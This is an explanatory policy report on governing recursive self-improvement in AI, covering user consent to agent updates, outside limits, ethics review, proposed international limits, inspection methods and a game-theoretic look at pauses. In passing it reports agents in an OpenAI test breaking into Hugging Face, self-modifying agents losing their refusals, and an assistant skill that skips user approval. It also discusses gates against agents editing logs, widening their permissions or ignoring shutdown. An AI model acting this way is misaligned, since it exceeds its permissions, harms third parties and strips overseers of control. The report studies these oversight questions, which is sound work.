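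In the United States, Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that company boards deploying recursive self-improvement are already exposed to liability under Delaware's duty of oversight, which dates from the 1996 Caremark case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks and not ignore warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith, and any money they win generally goes to the company rather than to the people harmed.

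### Telling users and letting them refuse

People who rely on an agent have good reason to want to know when it changes, because their experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. But if an assistant asked permission for every new tool, the user who had already complained about one click a week would be annoyed and would soon approve every request without reading it.

It would be better to ask the user only about changes that affect what the assistant may do without approval, who receives information, or how it judges people. A tool for converting dates could be listed in a monthly summary. For the skill that skips approval, the assistant would need to ask in plain words, "May I send documents to anyone you name without checking with you first?" The user who complained about the Friday report might well have said no.

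A right to refuse means little if the only alternative is to stop using the product. EU consumer law partly recognizes this. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a business can change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason and the business informs the consumer. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract without charge, unless the business lets them keep the unchanged version. The directive protects consumers, so it wouldn't help an employer. It also concerns changes made by a business, and it is unclear whether a tool that an agent writes for itself would count as one.

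Keeping the old version is harder when many people share an agent. If one employee refuses the upload tool and another accepts it, the vendor has to maintain two versions or let the employer decide for both. The employer could reasonably decide on changes that affect only convenience, but an employee should probably be able to refuse a change that sends their private information somewhere new.

### Values that no update may touch

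Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

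The code would settle the office assistant's dilemma by requiring it to keep asking for approval whenever the rules demand it, even if it becomes less efficient. But a code that works through training relies on the model's weights, and in the misevolution experiments, further training on harmless problems weakened models' refusals. The Centre and Neal both put the essential limits outside the system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* gives a theoretical reason for this, which is that safeguards inside a program that can modify itself are "provably rewritable from within."

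Only a few values are precise enough for an outside gate to enforce. A gate can stop an agent from editing its logs, widening its own permissions or ignoring a shutdown order. It can't enforce "treat job applicants fairly" or "disclose only what the recipient needs", because both are too hard to specify. Developers would have to test for fairness after updates, and the tests would miss some unfair updates.

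Someone also has to choose the list. Microsoft chose its own priorities, and a company that writes the rules for its own products may leave out rules that would drive customers away. Under one solution, the law would set limits that protect outsiders, the employer would add its own, and each user could add more. An agent could propose relaxing a limit, but only whoever set that limit could approve the change.

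Stricter limits can also do harm. An assistant that grows more cautious about unknown senders might stop answering emails from job applicants, so a rule that lets an agent freely tighten any limit would be too permissive. The people in charge also need a way to correct a bad limit, since protecting it from every update would make the mistake permanent.

### Contesting a change

Suppose the assistant ranks job applicants, and a woman who was rejected suspects the ranking was unfair. By the time she complains, the assistant has updated itself 30 times. Asking the current version to rank her again wouldn't show what happened, because it may give a different answer for different reasons.

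To challenge the decision, a rejected job applicant would first need to know that the assistant had ranked her. The employer would need to have kept that version of the assistant and the information it used, and somebody would need the authority to overturn the decision. EU data-protection law gives people some rights to human review of fully automated decisions. But if a manager glanced at the ranking before rejecting her, the employer might argue that a person had decided.

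If she is right, the same update probably affected other applicants who never complained. The employer should correct her result, test the update on all the applications it influenced, and contact the people whose results change. That requires an independent person who can order a review of the update itself. The Centre's panel would not do this, because it would supervise research at AI companies, not how employers use those companies' products.

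### Ethics review for research on self-modification

Zhang and colleagues reported that their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't need ethics board approval because it involved no human subjects. This fits the usual rules. In the United States, ethics boards review research that collects information about living people by interacting with them or using their private data. Federal rules also tell the boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. If the experiment had included a few volunteers, a board would have reviewed the risks to them, but not what self-modifying agents might do later.

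An experiment can also affect people who are not its subjects. During OpenAI's test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where nobody had agreed to take part.

Biosafety committees are a closer model. American institutions that receive federal health funding for recombinant DNA research must have one, and at least two of its members must come from outside the institution. The committee reviews both the experiment and its containment. A committee for self-modifying AI could ask what the agent can change, what it can access, who can stop it and whether it is safe to publish the resulting code.

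The amount of review could depend on the answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine could change only its own Python code and worked on programming tasks in a sandbox, so a short form and one independent reader might be enough. *Hyperagents*, in which agents could also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, would justify a full committee. A company whose model changes the training of its successor would need something like the Centre's panel, because a university-style committee inside the company would report to the people who want the research done.

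## Calls to limit recursive self-improvement and how a limit could be checked

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants outsiders to supervise self-improving AI because it expects the work to go ahead. Others want governments to restrict the work. In September 2026, while world leaders met at the UN, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement. A group of civil-society organisations asked for it to be limited "until it can be done safely." Neither defined recursive self-improvement precisely enough for an inspector to recognize a violation.

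### What the September texts ask for

The political leaders asked for the least. Twenty-two of them signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, on September 21. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

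The call doesn't mention recursive self-improvement or set a limit or deadline. Testing before deployment would also come too late to address the main worry, since a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing the model. The original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States or China.

FLI made two different demands within a week. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to impose and enforce an immediate halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". This would stop the research by law, and he gave no end date. Four days later, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to the leaders' call with a milder demand. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive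 self improvement* asked countries to press companies to limit its use until researchers have made it safe, which would leave companies to decide how much to limit it.

Brakel attributes his request to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. In an open letter on September 14, Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

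AI Safety Connect wrote the civil-society statement, *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), with CeSIA and The Future Society. It appeared on September 24 and has the most detail about enforcement. The signatories, who include FLI, want governments to turn the thresholds that companies have set for themselves into one common, independently verified threshold. An authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings.

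Merging the companies' thresholds would be difficult because OpenAI's allows a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's. The end condition, "until it can be done safely", is also vague. It could mean six months or forever, depending on who judges and on what evidence. Governments would have to define it in detail, like any other verifiable safety claim.

Senior people at the companies, including chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had asked for something more limited in July. In a statement that Clark reprinted in his newsletter, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicized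 a stronger demand, to stop frontier AI development altogether.

### What governments did next

On November 9, six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) in Paris. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but Google and Meta were not on the list published that day.

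The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also accepted independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. An inspector enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement would need all of this, but a common evaluation framework doesn't restrict how companies build their models.

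The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for self-improvement. FLI responded on November 18 with a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### Two attempts to draw the line

Any limit needs a rule for which systems it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is working on one and acknowledges that nobody agrees on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

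The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* can serve as a test for the first question. A system meets the definition if it can improve its own architecture, training process or code, the improvement makes it "meaningfully more capable", and the improved version makes further improvements.

China's Economic Observer took a different approach in July 2026, in an article republished as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), or "When AI starts building itself". It proposes five levels:

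1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimization towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation, with logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and modifies structures gets restricted resources and permissions, and outsiders must test it.
4. A system that does most of the research and development needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not, in principle, go ahead unsupervised. Every experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

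The article calls recursive self-improvement "full" when the AI finds its own weaknesses, proposes remedies, carries them out, evaluates the result independently and starts the next round, needing people less each time. It concludes that no public system had reached this stage.

The table applies both approaches to three systems.

| System | Institute's definition | Five-level scheme |
|---|---|---|
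| A coding assistant that writes what a researcher asks for | Not recursive, because it isn't changing itself | Level 1 |
| An agent that rewrites its own harness | Recursive if it becomes meaningfully more capable and the new version continues the work | Level 2 if it only optimizes towards a fixed goal, level 3 if it forms its own ideas for changing its structure |
| A model that runs the training of its successor | Recursive once a better successor does the same for the next model | Level 4 if it does most of the research, level 5 if it also judges the results and needs people less each round |

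The Darwin Gödel Machine is an awkward case for both because it fits the institute's definition quite well, as its improved agents produced further agents, but it was only a sandboxed experiment. Thousands of coding assistants could speed up a company's research enormously without any of them changing itself. A limit that followed the definition literally could therefore stop the experiment and allow the company to continue.

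The five-level scheme handles the company better because level 4 depends on how much of the work AI does, but the level can still be hard to determine. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee said OpenAI had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. This could be level 3 or level 4, depending on whether choosing the experiments counts as a large part of the research.

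The scheme adds four "gates" to keep the loop from closing. The first restricts a system's permission to modify itself and do original research, and the second controls its access to key resources. The third divides the steps among different systems, so that no single system can propose, make and judge a change. The fourth requires people to approve every major change before deployment. Dividing the steps looks the most useful, for the same reason as Neal's rule about proposers and judges. The approval requirement is easier to meet without real oversight, since a company could have one person click "approve" on every change and call the process supervised.

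### What an inspector could see

An inspector checking a limit on recursive self-improvement would need evidence of whether researchers or AI agents choose the experiments. At one company, a researcher might choose each experiment and have an agent run it, while at another the agent chooses and the researcher approves. Both companies could use the same number of chips, start the same training runs and keep logs with the same signatures, even though only the second is close to handing over its research.

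**Computing use** is the easiest thing to observe. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would take 30,000 chips about three months if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

A data centre that size is hard to hide, but what it is doing is less obvious, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating a model's attempts at problems, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests. Harness changes are barely visible. To the company supplying the language model, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine could have looked like any other customer's usage.

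An inspector who tracked only total computing use could also miss the acceleration that the limit is supposed to prevent. According to METR, faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, so such an inspector would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

An inspector could learn more from **training runs**. The company could register each large run in advance, listing its purpose, code and data, and signed records could later confirm that the registered run was the one that took place. But the register would not show whether a person or an AI proposed the run, and many improvements come from small experiments that nobody would want to register one by one.

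Approval records should name the person responsible for each change. They can't show whether that person understood the change, but the time spent on each approval is a clue. Someone who approved 200 proposals in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each. An inspector could also pick 30 decisions at random and ask the people who signed them to explain, without help from an AI system, why they preferred each change to the alternatives. If they couldn't explain ten of them, the approvals would be very weak evidence that people understood what they were approving.

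**Staff reports** are probably the best way to tell the two companies apart, because researchers know who chooses the experiments. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are less reliable. Staff also have to feel free to talk, which was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. An inspector should be able to interview people the company didn't select.

A GovAI paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends embedding auditors in AI companies. It also recommends that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. An auditor who sees this information every month could notice a change in who makes the decisions long before it affected the company's use of chips.

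GovAI also suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which would avoid the need to define recursive self-improvement. But measuring the speed takes time. About a year of benchmark results did not settle whether Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, so an inspector enforcing a legal limit of twice the old rate would not have known whether the company had broken it. To get an earlier warning, the inspector would still need access to the company's internal forecasts and unreleased models.

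The companies may accept some of this. Brakel notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site safety inspectors in September. For countries that don't trust each other, he favours investing in hardware verification, which could allow an agreement that includes both China and the United States. If chips could report how much computing they had done, foreign inspectors might not need to read a company's code. The inspectors would still face the problem that the two companies use their chips in the same way.

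### Safety first, and for which systems?

Sheth and colleagues argued at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, which keep developing new behaviour with no fixed end point. The misevolution experiments support this argument, because simple remedies applied afterwards usually recovered only part of the lost safety.

But most of those agents were small and worked on narrow tasks, so the experiments don't show that a company's research models will deteriorate in the same way. A rule about deployment would also leave out internal use. The civil-society groups include internal use, but that makes their rule much harder to check.

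### A pause without everyone

A company that stops alone may fall behind. The Economic Observer article cites Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who concluded that developers could in theory slow down a self-improving system, but that competition gives them little incentive to do so without outside pressure. The article found no major company that had slowed its own development as of July. Governments have the same problem. According to Aguirre's account of the UN meeting, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

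*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. Conitzer also argues that we do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes, so any numbers put into such a game are guesses. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not Conitzer's.

Two developers, A and B, can each start or wait. If both wait, nothing changes and each scores 0. A developer that starts alone gains 10 if all goes well, while the other loses 5. If both start and all goes well, each gains 2. A catastrophe costs each of them 100, whoever caused it. The chance of one is 5% if one developer starts and 8% if both do, because a race leaves less time for care. Starting alone is then worth

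0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The other payoffs follow in the same way, with A's first in each pair:

| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −9.75, 4.5 |
| **A starts** | 4.5, −9.75 | −6.16, −6.16 |

A does better by starting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both start, and both end up worse off than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to wait means little unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

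If the chance of catastrophe rises to 20% if one developer starts and 25% if both do, starting alone is worth −12, so neither wants to start while the other is waiting. If B starts, A gets −23.5 by joining and −24 by waiting, so A narrowly prefers to join. In this version, inspection alone could be enough, because each developer only needs to be sure that the other is waiting.

People who disagree about a pause may therefore be disagreeing about the risk. If the risk is 20%, a developer wants reassurance about its rival, and if it is 5%, the developer also needs to face a penalty for cheating. B could impose that penalty by starting too once it finds out, which would cut A's payoff from 4.5 to −6.16. A would then lose on average by cheating if the chance of detection were above about 42%. Detection would not have to be nearly certain, but B would have to find out early enough to catch up,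 and a benchmark trend that takes a year to measure might be too slow.

Aguirre also wants countries to exclude companies from their markets if they can't meet basic safety requirements, which could serve as another penalty. In the 5% game, halving the gain from starting alone, from 10 to 5, would be enough to make waiting the better choice when the other developer waits. Countries with no leading developer could help impose this penalty, so a limit might not require every government to agree at the outset. Market exclusion would probably do little to deter a developer whose main customer is its own country's military.

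### What a limit would cost

A GovAI publication says that rapid self-improvement could bring unprecedented breakthroughs in science and industry, as well as extreme risks. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that misplaced restrictions could slow innovation, reduce global welfare and even "impede breakthroughs that could help to make AI safe." He also worries about focusing narrowly on insignificant paths to danger.

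Whether an AI system would want to improve itself matters less if a company tells it to, as OpenAI does when its systems run experiments under human direction. A more serious problem is that a limit on all automated AI research would also slow safety research, such as work on monitoring and alignment. If the limit exempted safety research, companies could label much of their work as safety research, and an inspector would again see the same agents using the same chips, whichever kind of work they were doing.

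The investor Ralston replies in *Stop!* (2026) that the benefits don't depend on recursive self-improvement. Developers could build specialized systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and people have only begun to use existing models. This is a good answer for many near-term benefits, but a weaker one for problems that existing and specialized systems can't solve. Nobody knows how many such problems there are or how much sooner self-improving AI would solve them.

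### Does the term describe a real process?

Salvaggio questions what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. AI agents are usually copies of the same trained model, and he argues that a loop of copies will converge on the same ideas unless something adds variety. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Recent gains came largely from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and he doubts that those gains carry over to choosing what to research.

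He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which models received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The papers' human authors then graded the work. The models could build the software for the experiments, but they were bad at recognizing that an approach had failed and starting again.

That is good evidence that those models could not yet run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence about research in which people still choose the direction, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled concerns exactly that kind of work. Progress could also slow for other reasons. The Economic Observer article summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that the speed of improvement depends on a ratio:

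speed of improvement = effort put into improving the system / difficulty of improving it further

AI adds to the effort, but the difficulty rises as researchers use up the easy discoveries, the data and the available electricity.

If Salvaggio is right, a narrow ban on research loops that run without people would give up little, because those loops wouldn't achieve much anyway. A broad limit on AI that helps to build AI would give up far more, since it would restrict ordinary programming tools to prevent something that might never happen. His doubts therefore support a narrow limit more than they support having no limit.
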